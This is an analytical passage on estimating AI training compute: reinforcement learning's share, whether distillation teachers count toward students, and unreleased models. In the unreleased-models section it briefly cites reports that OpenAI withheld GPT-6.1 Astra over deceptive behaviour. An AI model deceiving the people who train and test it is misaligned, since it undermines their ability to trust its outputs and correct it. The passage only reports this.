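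Strong reasoning can take more compute than the low shares for the Nvidia and Microsoft models suggest. Before RL, both developers fine-tuned their models on worked examples that other reasoning models had written, and the table leaves out the compute behind those other models. Epoch AI therefore doubts that much can be inferred from either model about the RL compute of o1 or its successor, o3.

Compute per step is also a poor guide. In the Ascend tests, one RL step on DeepSeek-V3.2, a later version of V3, took about 50 minutes on 512 chips, or 427 chip-hours. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor of R1, for about 8,000 steps. At 427 chip-hours per step, that training would have taken 3.4 million chip-hours, more than V3's pre-training and over 20 times the textbook's figure for R1. The chips, batch sizes and rollout lengths presumably differed between the Ascend tests and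 R1-Zero's training.

Counting experiments would raise RL's share further. The models' technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes how the team ran each post-training stage several times with different settings. For fine-tuning, the team ran four versions in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. If one version went forward, the other three used 27,648 chip-hours without contributing to the final model. Morrison and colleagues found that RL accounted for 17% of the project's chip-hours when they included development, whereas all post-training accounted for 8% of the chip-hours in the final runs.

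In all these models, RL used much less compute than pre-training. The one claim of a higher share is second-hand. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that the coding-tool maker Cursor disclosed that post-training for its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pre-training the base model. "Compute" here could mean either operations or chip time.

### How Grok 4's compute divides

xAI's chart poses the same problem for a much larger run. It shows pre-training in white and RL in orange for successive versions of Grok. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, takes it to suggest that RL for Grok 4 had reached the level of pre-training. The chart also put Grok 4's pre-training level with Grok 3's, which is consistent with xAI having reused the same base model.

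If Grok 3's estimated 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was nearly all pre-training, the chart and Epoch AI's database allow several totals:

| Reading | RL compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 total (FLOP) | Increase over Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL equals pre-training in operations | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 7.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.0x |
| RL is the difference between Epoch AI's two entries | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.4x |
| RL equals pre-training in chip time, at a fifth of the utilisation | 0.7 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.2x |

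The last interpretation is based on prices. xAI charged customers $3 per million input tokens for Grok 4 and $15 per million output tokens. Processing input resembles pre-training and producing output resembles generating rollouts, so the price ratio could reflect how much more chip time an output token takes. If it does, generating rollouts performs a fifth as many operations as pre-training in the same chip time.

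This argument probably underestimates RL's operations, because generation accounts for only a quarter of them and the rest come from updates, which resemble pre-training. If generation runs at a fifth of the utilisation of pre-training and the updates run at the full rate, each RL token uses 8N FLOP but takes as much chip time as 16N FLOP of pre-training. In the same chip time, RL would therefore perform half as many operations as pre-training, or about 1.75 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is close to the difference between Epoch AI's entries. Idle chips, as in the Olmo run, would lower the ratio towards a fifth.

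If Grok 4 was trained in 16-bit and split its chip time equally between pre-training and RL, it can't have reached 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the 246 million H100-hours that Epoch AI estimates, and prices at $490 million. Reaching that total would take an average utilisation of 57% of the chips' 16-bit peak. With RL at 10% utilisation, pre-training would have needed 104%, which is impossible. Even with RL at 20%, pre-training would have needed 94%.

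The simplest fix is to assume that xAI used 8-bit arithmetic. Half the hours at 40% of the 8-bit peak give 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pre-training, the same as the Grok 3 estimate. The other half at 10% give 0.9 × 10²⁶ for RL, making 4.4 × 10²⁶ in all. But xAI may also have used more chip-hours than Epoch AI estimates, or fewer operations, or a smaller share of its time for RL. xAI's public statements are too vague to tell which of these explanations is right.

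The dispute matters more for the RL figure than for the total. Across the readings in the table, the RL figure varies by a factor of five. The total varies by a factor of 1.7, which is well within the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for its best estimates.

### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

OpenAI seems to have used RL to make GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 with less total training compute. It published no compute figures for either model, so this is an inference from which uses of compute were worthwhile at the time. Epoch AI argues that new reasoning methods made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Post-training was then about 1% of the total, so tripling it would have added only about 2%.

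Epoch AI estimates that the same methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a developer could match a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough because it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

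OpenAI could in principle have applied as much RL to GPT-4.5. But rollouts from a larger model take more compute, and so do the experiments needed to find good settings. Suitable problems were also scarce. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose to push RL as far as it could on a smaller model instead of waiting.

Epoch AI estimates GPT-4.5's training compute from hardware, assuming that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days. Pairing the smaller chip count with the shorter run and the larger count with the longer run gives 86 to 396 million chip-hours. At 30% utilisation, that is 0.9 to 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the database value of 2.1 × 10²⁶ falls near the middle.

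If GPT-5's RL used between 10% and 200% as much compute as its pre-training, the pre-training would need 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the low end for total training compute to match GPT-4.5's, but only 0.7 × 10²⁶ at the high end. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A base model at that limit with RL at 200% would total 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just below GPT-4.5.

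Epoch AI's ranking therefore holds across the whole range if GPT-5 had a base of ordinary size and the GPT-4.5 estimate is about right. If GPT-4.5 was at the bottom of its range, RL at about half of pre-training could be enough to reverse the order. The evidence supports saying that GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, but a ratio between the two totals would be guesswork.

### Training on top of an existing model

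Whether more RL on an old base model counts as a new run depends on what the figure is for. The compute needed to make a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 includes the pre-training of V3, but a measure of how much compute a company committed to a single job should include only the new stage. If pre-training is included, Grok 4 is the largest known run. If only the new stage counts and xAI reused Grok 3's base, Grok 4's run was about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 3 is still the largest.

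Including the base in each model's total leads to double counting only if someone adds the totals together, as with the entries for V3 and R1. The totals for the two 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, which share a base, add up to 2.35 million chip-hours, but the team used only 1.22 million. When Denain and Wu estimated what OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent on final training runs, they counted a shared base only once.

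The inclusive rule gives odd results when another company trained the base model. Chen and colleagues estimate that the final training run for the larger Thomson model cost less than $450,000 over three weeks, and the project never used more than 368 chips at a time. The inclusive total adds Alibaba's pre-training, which Thomson Reuters neither ran nor paid for. That total is still sensible to compare with the model's abilities, but it would be misleading evidence of what Thomson Reuters could train by itself.

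Repeated extensions also complicate the record series. Suppose a company pre-trains a base model with 100 units of compute and then adds 20 units of RL in each of five successive versions. The last version has a total of 200 units, although no stage used more than 100. A list of models would show a new record with each version, while a list of runs would show none after the first. A database could settle most such cases by giving both the total compute for every model and the compute added since the previous version.

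### One sum, separate series or weighted compute

Adding pre-training and RL compute together treats them as two uses of one budget, as developers have to. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) takes the same approach. In its experiments, which included models with only 20 million parameters, more pre-training was the better use of a small budget, and the best share for RL rose as the budget grew. The fitted rule covers only the range of compute tested, so it can't be used to work out RL's share for Grok 4. But if something similar holds for large models, developers should shift compute towards RL as their budgets grow. A series that leaves out RL would then show a slowdown even if total training compute kept growing as before.

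Pre-training and RL are also becoming harder to tell apart. In *RLP* (2025), a small model does RL during what would normally be pre-training, generating reasoning before it predicts the next part of a text. The run processed only 170 million tokens of input text but used as much compute as ordinary training on about 6 billion tokens, 35 times as many. Applying 6ND to the input text would miss nearly all of that compute. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) mixes ordinary text prediction into the RL updates, and its compute figures include that text along with the generation and training. Splitting such a run into pre-training and RL would require an arbitrary rule.

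Separate series still have an advantage for forecasting. The two kinds of training have grown at different rates and face different limits, since pre-training needs text and RL needs problems that a scoring system can grade. Growth in RL barely shows in a combined total until RL is large. If pre-training stays constant and RL rises from 0.1% to 10% of it, RL has grown a hundredfold but the total has grown by only about 10%.

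A separate RL series for the largest models would contain almost no data. For Grok 4, outsiders know the total compute better than the amount used for either pretraining or RL. A split is worth publishing when a developer reports one, as the Olmo team does, but for closed models it would mostly reflect analysts' assumptions.

Another proposal is to weight compute by its effect on capability. Epoch AI compares o1 with GPT-4o, the model from which OpenAI probably made it. The score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, although the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. An unweighted sum therefore makes the two models look almost the same. The same amount of extra pre-training would hardly have changed the score. Weighting would also change how GPT-5 compares with GPT-4.5. If reasoning methods are worth a tenfold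 increase in pre-training, a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training would count as 6 × 10²⁶, well above GPT-4.5.

But nobody has a stable weight for RL. Ord found from OpenAI's published charts that a hundredfold increase in RL computation raised o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 33% to 66%. A hundredfold increase in the computation used to answer the questions raised it from about 20% to 80%. By this measure, RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as answering does to give the same improvement. Ord combined this result with earlier estimates of how computation used to answer trades off against training, and concluded that RL would have to grow a millionfold to match the benefit of a hundredfold increase in pre-training.

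By Ord's figures, tripling RL compute helps about as much as multiplying pre-training compute by 1.4. Epoch AI claimed that tripling post-training compute helps at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. They disagree partly because Ord counts the effect of reasoning models' longer answers separately, while a simple comparison of o1 with GPT-4o doesn't. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies to Ord that there is little data on scaling RL and that RL has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. If so, a weight for RL fitted to 2024 models is already out of date.

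A weighted total is also circular in the same way as compute estimates worked back from benchmark scores, because capability determines the weights. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* takes a better approach, treating reasoning training as an improvement in method that gets more from nearly the same compute. The FLOP count then measures only the resources used, and what they achieved is measured separately.

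The unweighted sum is therefore the best main figure for the size of a training run, provided that it comes with chip-hours and a breakdown by stage wherever the developer supplies them. Chip-hours can't replace the sum, because an hour on a new chip may deliver several times as many operations as an hour on an old one.

### Why tenfold growth every few months has to end

OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and said o3 had used ten times as much training compute. Epoch AI thinks this figure almost certainly referred to RL alone, because OpenAI's chart included versions with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute that still scored about 25% on AIME. A model trained with so little compute in total would probably have failed at such problems.

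RL could grow this fast only because it started so small. In the table, pre-training stays at 1 unit while RL increases tenfold at each step.

| RL relative to pre-training | Total compute | Increase in the total from the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | (start) |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8x |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5x |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2x |

If the supply of chips and money lets total training compute grow four- to fivefold a year, it can grow about 1.6x to 1.7x in four months. That is easily enough to raise RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, but slightly too little to raise it from 10% to 100%. The next tenfold increase in RL needs 5.5 times the total compute, which would take 13 to 15 months instead of four. From then on, RL makes up most of the total and can't grow much faster than the total does.

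A company could put this off by shrinking pre-training, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-5, or by taking chips away from experiments and customers. Both options are limited, since a company can reassign each chip only once. RL may hit other limits first. Epoch AI points to the limited supply of hard problems that can be scored reliably, and to the experiments needed to find out which problems and reward models work.

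Epoch AI expected RL to catch up with the largest total runs by 2026 if it kept growing tenfold every three to five months from around R1's level. Judging by R1's chip-hours, that level was roughly 6 to 20 times lower than Epoch AI assumed, which would delay the catch-up by about three to five months if RL grew tenfold every four months. In November 2025, Ord judged that RL at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity but was probably close. Ord estimated that RL compute had by then grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. If training grows 5x a year, a doubling equals about five months of growth.

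## Should a teacher model's compute count towards its student?

Counting a teacher's compute can raise a smaller model's total far more than counting reinforcement learning, which at most doubles the total for Grok 4. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, learned partly from a much larger model called Behemoth. Maverick's own training took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and adding all of Behemoth's compute would bring the total to up to 30 times that. But counting teachers hardly changes the largest figure on a list of models if the list also includes the teacher.

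### How one model trains another

In ordinary pre-training, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities are compared with the token that came next. Classic distillation replaces that one right answer with the teacher's probabilities. If a text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", ordinary training treats every word other than "Canberra" as equally wrong. A teacher might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 6%, so the student also learns that "Sydney" is a better guess than "banana". The teacher has to process all the text that the student learns from, but it doesn't have to generate any.

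The teacher can also write text that the developer trains the student on like any other text. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* gives this as the everyday meaning of "distillation", as when people say that Chinese companies distil from GPT or Claude. This method doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, so a company can use it with a competitor's model by paying for the model's answers.

In codistillation, the teacher and student train at the same time. The teacher already makes predictions about each text for its own training, and the student uses those predictions as targets.

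### Three separate costs

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a formula for the compute of classic distillation. With the usual 2 FLOP per parameter per token for a forward pass, it simplifies to:

total ≈ 6NₛDₛ + 2NₜDₛ + 6NₜDₜ

Nₛ and Nₜ are the active parameters of the student and the teacher, and Dₛ and Dₜ are the numbers of tokens they train on. The terms are the compute used to train the student, run the teacher on the student's text, and train the teacher.

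The original formula has two optional teacher terms, one for training the teacher and one for running it on the student's text. If the teacher already exists and the developer has stored its predictions, both terms are left out and only the student's training counts. If the developer trains a teacher for one student and runs it on all the student's text, both terms are included.

Running the teacher takes only a forward pass, but the teacher is usually larger than the student. If it has more than three times the student's active parameters, running it takes more compute than training the student.

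When the teacher generates text, it also uses about 2Nₜ FLOP for each token, plus the compute for processing its instructions. Generating text takes much more chip time than processing existing text, for the same reason that rollouts do in reinforcement learning. But text is easy to store and reuse. A full set of probabilities takes far more space, because each position needs one number for every token in the vocabulary, which often has 100,000 or more.

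### Llama 4 under each rule

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives Behemoth 288 billion active parameters. Maverick and a third model, Scout, have 17 billion each, and according to Meta's *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E*, the documentation published with the models, they trained on about 22 trillion and 40 trillion tokens. If Behemoth trained on 30 trillion tokens, the three terms for Maverick are:

training Maverick: 6 × (17 × 10⁹) × (22 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

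running Behemoth on Maverick's text: 2 × (288 × 10⁹) × (22 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

training Behemoth: 6 × (288 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI gives the same figure for Behemoth but calls it preliminary, because Meta was still training the model. The figure's weak point is the assumption that Behemoth processed 30 trillion tokens, since Meta said only that its overall data mixture contained more than 30 trillion. With Maverick's 22 trillion tokens, Behemoth's total would be 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and with Scout's 40 trillion it would be 6.9 × 10²⁵. Meta also reported that Behemoth's pre-training ran on about 32,000 chips at 390 trillion FLOP/s each. At that speed, 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 48 days, so training on 30 trillion tokens would have been feasible.

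The table shows what each counting rule would give for the two smaller models.

| What the student's total includes | Maverick (FLOP) | Scout (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Also running Behemoth on every token | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Its own training and half of Behemoth's | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Its own training and all of Behemoth's | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 5.6 × 10²⁵ |
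| All three costs in full | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.9 × 10²⁵ |

The rows that include running Behemoth on every token overstate the compute Meta used for Maverick. Meta codistilled the two models, so Behemoth's own training supplied the targets for most of Maverick's data, and Meta ran Behemoth separately only on data added for Maverick. If "most" means at least half, these separate runs took no more than 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Maverick's total including these runs is then between 2.2 and 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, instead of 1.5 × 10²⁵.

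Behemoth's other forward passes are already part of its 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so adding them to Maverick as well would count them twice. Meta described codistillation only for Maverick. It said Behemoth also taught Scout but didn't explain how, so running Behemoth for Scout could have taken anywhere from no extra compute to the full 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The chip-hours Meta reported for Maverick also suggest that they don't cover running Behemoth on every token. Maverick took 2.38 million H100-hours, so each chip averaged about 260 trillion FLOP/s if we count only the student's own training, which is a plausible speed. If those hours had included running Behemoth too, each chip would have averaged 1,740 trillion FLOP/s, or 88% of its 8-bit peak, which no large run achieves. At the speed Meta reported for Behemoth's pre-training, running Behemoth on all that text would have taken about 9 million chip-hours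 by itself.

So Meta's published training hours leave out nearly all of the teacher's compute. The table has no row for Behemoth, which by the estimate above took about 37 million chip-hours to train, five times as many as Scout and Maverick together.

### What became of Behemoth

Meta seems never to have released Behemoth. *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, May 2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had postponed the release to the autumn or later because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta had never publicly committed to a date.

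According to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, sources had told the New York Times by July that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of disappointing internal results. Testing reportedly stopped when Meta opened its new Superintelligence Lab. Analytics India Magazine reported that Meta had become unlikely to release the model soon. The lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, and Fortune (2026) described Llama 4 as the last model before it. Meta's download page, *Llama 4*, offers Scout and Maverick.

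If the sources were right that training finished, 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is a more reasonable estimate than it was in April 2025, though the token count is still an assumption.

### Text written by a teacher

Microsoft's phi-4 is a small model that learned largely from text written by another company's model. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) reports that it has 14 billion parameters and was pre-trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Synthetic text made up 40% of that training and rewritten web pages another 15%. Epoch AI estimates, without giving a derivation, that generating the synthetic data with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the teacher took compute equal to about 25% of phi-4's pre-training compute.

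Pre-training phi-4 took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND formula, so a quarter of that is 2.1 × 10²³. The synthetic text and the rewritten pages each contain about 290 billion distinct tokens. If GPT-4o wrote just those 580 billion tokens, the estimate implies that it has about 180 billion active parameters. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, so outsiders can't check this.

GPT-4o probably wrote more text than was kept. For many questions, Abdin and colleagues generated several answers and kept the most common one, and also had models criticise and revise drafts. The true share could therefore be above 25%, or GPT-4o could be smaller than the calculation suggests.

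The share would have been much higher if the Microsoft team hadn't reused the text. They trained phi-4 on the synthetic data almost 14 times and on the rewritten pages about five times. Generating new text for all 5.5 trillion of those tokens would have taken about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice as much as training phi-4. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case because it relied heavily on synthetic data.

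At a large company, even a modest share of development spending could buy a lot of synthetic data. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. Generating synthetic data was one of several uses of the other $4.5 billion. If synthetic data took a tenth of that, it cost nearly as much as all the final runs combined.

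Epoch AI leaves the compute used to run a teacher out of the student's total, which is hard to reconcile with counting the rollouts that a model generates for itself during RL. If a developer has another model generate similar answers and then fine-tunes on them, the compute used to generate them isn't counted. A developer may use RL only because it has no better model to generate the answers. It would be more consistent to count the compute used to run the teacher whenever a developer runs it for a particular student.

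### Is the teacher's training part of the student's?

A student's abilities partly depend on its teacher's training, which is the argument for counting the teacher's compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT that kept 97% of the original's performance with 3% of BERT's training compute. Judging DistilBERT by its own compute alone would make it look much weaker than it was.

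Maverick shows a similar gap. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Meta reported 85.5% for the pre-trained Maverick and 85.2% for Llama 3.1 405B, an earlier model trained with about 17 times as much compute. Distillation can't explain the whole gap, because Maverick also uses a mixture-of-experts design and newer training data. Scout had the same teacher and nearly twice Maverick's own training compute, but scored only 79.6%.

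Experiments by Busbridge and colleagues are evidence against counting all of a teacher's training compute towards its student. The researchers trained students from teachers of many sizes, using models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and found that the teacher's size and training data affected the student only through how well the teacher predicted text. If one developer needs ten times as much compute as another to make an equally good teacher, both will get equally good students. Adding the teacher's compute would make the first developer's student look like a far larger project even though it is no more capable.

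Improving the teacher sometimes made the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap, which appears when the teacher's predictions become too hard for the student to imitate. When this happens, extra teacher compute lowers the student's performance, but counting it would raise the student's compute total.

They also compared distillation with ordinary training at the same total compute. When that total included training the teacher, ordinary training always produced a better student of a given size. A FLOP spent on the teacher therefore improves the student less than a FLOP spent on the student directly. These models were far smaller than Behemoth and trained on a single English web dataset, so the exact trade-off may differ at larger scale. But the result is unsurprising, because otherwise a developer could always save compute by training an extra model first.

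In these experiments, when the budget covered all three uses of compute, the best teacher for a single student was only slightly larger than the student. Behemoth has 17 times Maverick's active parameters, so Meta presumably didn't build it just to teach two small models. Meta had also described it as one of the smartest language models in the world.

A student can also outscore its teacher on one test and do much worse on another, which makes it hard to measure how much it gained from the teacher. Phi-4 scored 56% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 51% for its teacher, GPT-4o, but only 3% on a test of short factual questions, where GPT-4o scored 39%. Adding GPT-4o's training compute, which Epoch AI estimated at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would multiply phi-4's total by about 46.

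The case for counting a base model's compute, as Epoch AI does, is stronger than the case for counting a teacher's. A model built on a base model starts with the base model's parameters and keeps most of what they encode, whereas a distilled student often starts with random parameters, which are adjusted only during its own training run.

### What goes wrong with each rule

Suppose a company trains a teacher with 100 units of compute and uses it to teach several students, each of which takes 4 units to train. If we ignore the compute needed to run the teacher, there are two obvious ways to assign its 100 units.

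| Number of students | Each student's total if it carries the whole teacher | Each student's total if the students share the teacher equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 104 |
| 2 | 104 | 54 |
| 5 | 104 | 24 |
| 10 | 104 | 14 |

With five students, the company has used a total of 120 units of compute. If the teacher's full compute counts towards each student, the students' totals add up to 520 units, or 620 with the teacher's own entry.

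The duplication would matter even if nobody added the totals together, because it would rank small models among the largest. If all of Behemoth's training were included, Scout and Maverick would have been among the five largest models at release and so entered Epoch AI's top-five trend, though neither comes close on its own training alone. A company with a very large teacher could fill the whole top five with students that took little compute to train, and the trend would then count the teacher's run five times.

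Counting all of a teacher's compute towards its student also means that the student always ranks above the teacher. A model distilled from Grok 4 would count as the largest training run in the world, even if it were small enough for a phone. If OpenAI had used GPT-4.5 to write some of GPT-5's training text, GPT-5 would count as the larger run, however little compute its own training used.

Dividing the teacher's compute equally among its students avoids counting it more than once, but a student's total then depends on how many more the company trains later. In the example, the first student's total falls from 104 to 24 when the company trains four more, even though that student's training hasn't changed. Outsiders would also need to know how many students the teacher had, including any the company didn't release.

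Another option is to count a teacher's training compute only if the company built the model to teach. This makes sense for DeepSeek-V4, whose specialist models were steps towards the final one, and including their extra training would give a better figure for the whole project. But the rule depends on the company's plans, which can change. In April 2025, Meta intended Behemoth to be a product. After Meta dropped that plan, Behemoth's main remaining use was teaching, so the rule would have added as much as 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to Maverick's total months after Maverick's release.

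Counting a teacher's compute is more difficult when the teacher had a teacher of its own. If each model's total includes its teacher's full total, it includes the compute of every earlier model in the chain. The last of ten successive models that each took 100 units to train would have a total of 1,000 units. If each model instead takes five times as much compute as its teacher, all the earlier models together add only about 25% to the latest model's own compute. The chain also has no natural starting point, because ordinary web text now includes a lot of writing by earlier models.

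The least bad rule is to count the teacher's training compute only in the teacher's own entry, and to count the student's training compute plus any compute used to run the teacher for it in the student's entry. A database could record which model taught which, as Epoch AI already does for base models. Readers could then calculate the total for a family of models by adding up the compute of its members, counting each run once.

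By this method, the Llama 4 models Behemoth, Maverick and Scout total 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding the compute for running Behemoth separately for the students brings the total to at most 8.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### When a teacher changes the record

If the teacher is on the list, the choice of rule makes little difference to the largest total. Dividing the full distillation formula by the teacher's training compute gives:

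student's inclusive total ÷ teacher's total ≈ 1 + NₛDₛ/(NₜDₜ) + Dₛ/(3Dₜ)

For a student a tenth of the teacher's size that trains on the same number of tokens, the result is 1.43, so even the most inclusive rule would raise the maximum by only 43%. That is about three months of growth if compute increases four to five times a year. Codistillation removes most of the separate compute for running the teacher, so the increase is nearer 10%. For Maverick the increase is between 4% and 16%, depending on how often Meta ran Behemoth separately. Only a student that trained on far more text than its teacher would raise the maximum much further, because running the teacher would then take more compute than training it.

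These increases are well within the error of the estimates. None of the Llama 4 totals would have set a record anyway, because the much larger Grok 3 had come out two months earlier.

Distillation affects which run is listed as the largest mainly when the teacher is missing from the list. Suppose a company trains an internal model with 10²⁷ FLOP and releases only a student that took 10²⁶. Grok 4 would still be listed as the largest run, at 5 × 10²⁶, despite the teacher's run being twice that size. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would make the maximum about right but attribute it to the wrong model. Listing the teacher separately would correct both the figure and the name. Both corrections require knowing that the teacher exists and roughly how much compute it took.

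Epoch AI may have removed Behemoth from its list or lowered its compute estimate. The fifth-largest model in its November 2026 table has 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Behemoth can't still be there at its old figure of 5.2 × 10²⁵. If Behemoth was removed, the Llama 4 project is left with two models, each with less than a tenth of Behemoth's compute.

Meta was unusually open in naming its teacher model and giving its size. Epoch AI also has a statement from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't involve any larger or more expensive model. Without such statements, outsiders can't tell how much of a closed model's performance came from a teacher.

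A strong teacher also inflates compute estimates based on a student's benchmark scores. Estimating Maverick's training compute from its MMLU score, with Llama 3.1 405B as the reference, would give about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 17 times the compute of Maverick's own training. If a closed model has a hidden teacher, such an estimate may already include some of the teacher's contribution, so adding the teacher's compute would count that part twice.

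## Should models that were never released count?

Every model is unreleased for a while, and some are never released. OpenAI probably finished its main training run for GPT-4.5 about five months before releasing the model to the public. In September 2026 the company described an internal model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", and it still hadn't released that model in late November. A list that leaves out unreleased models can lag well behind what developers have trained, but including them requires compute figures that outsiders rarely have.

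### Five kinds of unreleased model

A company may abandon a run partway, withhold a finished model, offer it only to selected users, keep it for its own staff, or train experimental models it never meant to release.

Abandoned runs are the hardest to document, because a company that stops a large run has little reason to announce it. None of the well-known cases from 2024 to 2026 is clearly an abandoned run. Meta's Behemoth comes close, but press reports said that Meta had finished training it. An abandoned run can still be very large. A planned 10²⁷ FLOP run stopped at 60% would have used 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Grok 4's estimated total.

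GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a model held back, because OpenAI confirmed it. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), the company said on 28 September 2026 that, for safety reasons, it would not release the model. *OpenAI Reportedly Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's Release Over Deceptive Behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report of the decision. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026). If the Astra models share a base model, as their version numbers suggest, GPT-6.1 probably added little compute to GPT-6's total. GPT-6.2's total already includes any GPT-6.1 training that OpenAI carried over.

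The evidence for Claude 3.5 Opus is weaker because it comes from the press. A Bloomberg article from November 2024, excerpted on Simon Willison's blog, quotes Anthropic as saying that removing mentions of Opus from its website was a marketing decision. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, said the company still planned to release the model but wouldn't commit to a date. A month later, *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that Anthropic had finished the model and that it performed well. According to the passage quoted in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, Anthropic used the model to generate synthetic data and for reward modelling, which improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

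Amodei said that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't involve any larger or more expensive model. This contradicts part of that report, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic finished Claude 3.5 Opus. Anthropic has released several later Opus models, but never one with that name.

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected users in spring 2026. Anthropic's June 2026 system card covers a later model in the same line, Claude Mythos 5. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the LessWrong forum, estimates that training Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the figure for Grok 4. The calculation assumes 200,000 H100 chips running for three months at 40% of their 8-bit peak, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It shows that a company of Anthropic's size could have done such a run, but gives no evidence of how many chips Anthropic used or for how long. At 20% utilisation, the same chips would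 give about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The best-documented model used only inside a company is the one that produced OpenAI's recent mathematics. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI said it had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts, according to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026). It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) attributed the manuscripts to the same model as the Navier–Stokes proof and reported on 29 November that the model was still not public.

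Even impressive proofs are weak evidence of how much compute was used to train a model. OpenAI tried the model on about 4,000 problems, and each selected result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning in ChatGPT Pro. Some of the improvement over GPT-6 Astra could come from longer reasoning or a better training method. Anthropic also has an unreleased research version of one of its models, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

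Experimental runs are the most common kind of unreleased run. Before a company commits months of chip time to a final run, it tests its methods in smaller ones, often called derisking runs. Epoch AI leaves these out of its cost estimate for GPT-4.5. Most are presumably far too small to set a record, although together they can use more compute than the final run.

### Why a public database misses them

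Epoch AI's database could list most of these models, because its rules don't require release. Epoch AI labels models that the public can't access "Unreleased", so a model open only to selected companies could count as unreleased even if thousands of their employees use it.

Finding unreleased models is the harder part. Epoch AI watches news coverage, company releases and benchmarks. For its earlier list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, it searched recent releases, top benchmark scores, and the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models. An unreleased model normally appears in none of these. Epoch AI exhaustively reviewed the releases of only seven companies that it knew had enough hardware, and Anthropic was not one of them.

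Even when researchers know that an unreleased model exists, they may be unable to estimate its compute, because the company may never publish its size, hardware or benchmark scores. The mathematics model could have an entry today, because OpenAI has confirmed that it exists, but the compute column would be blank.

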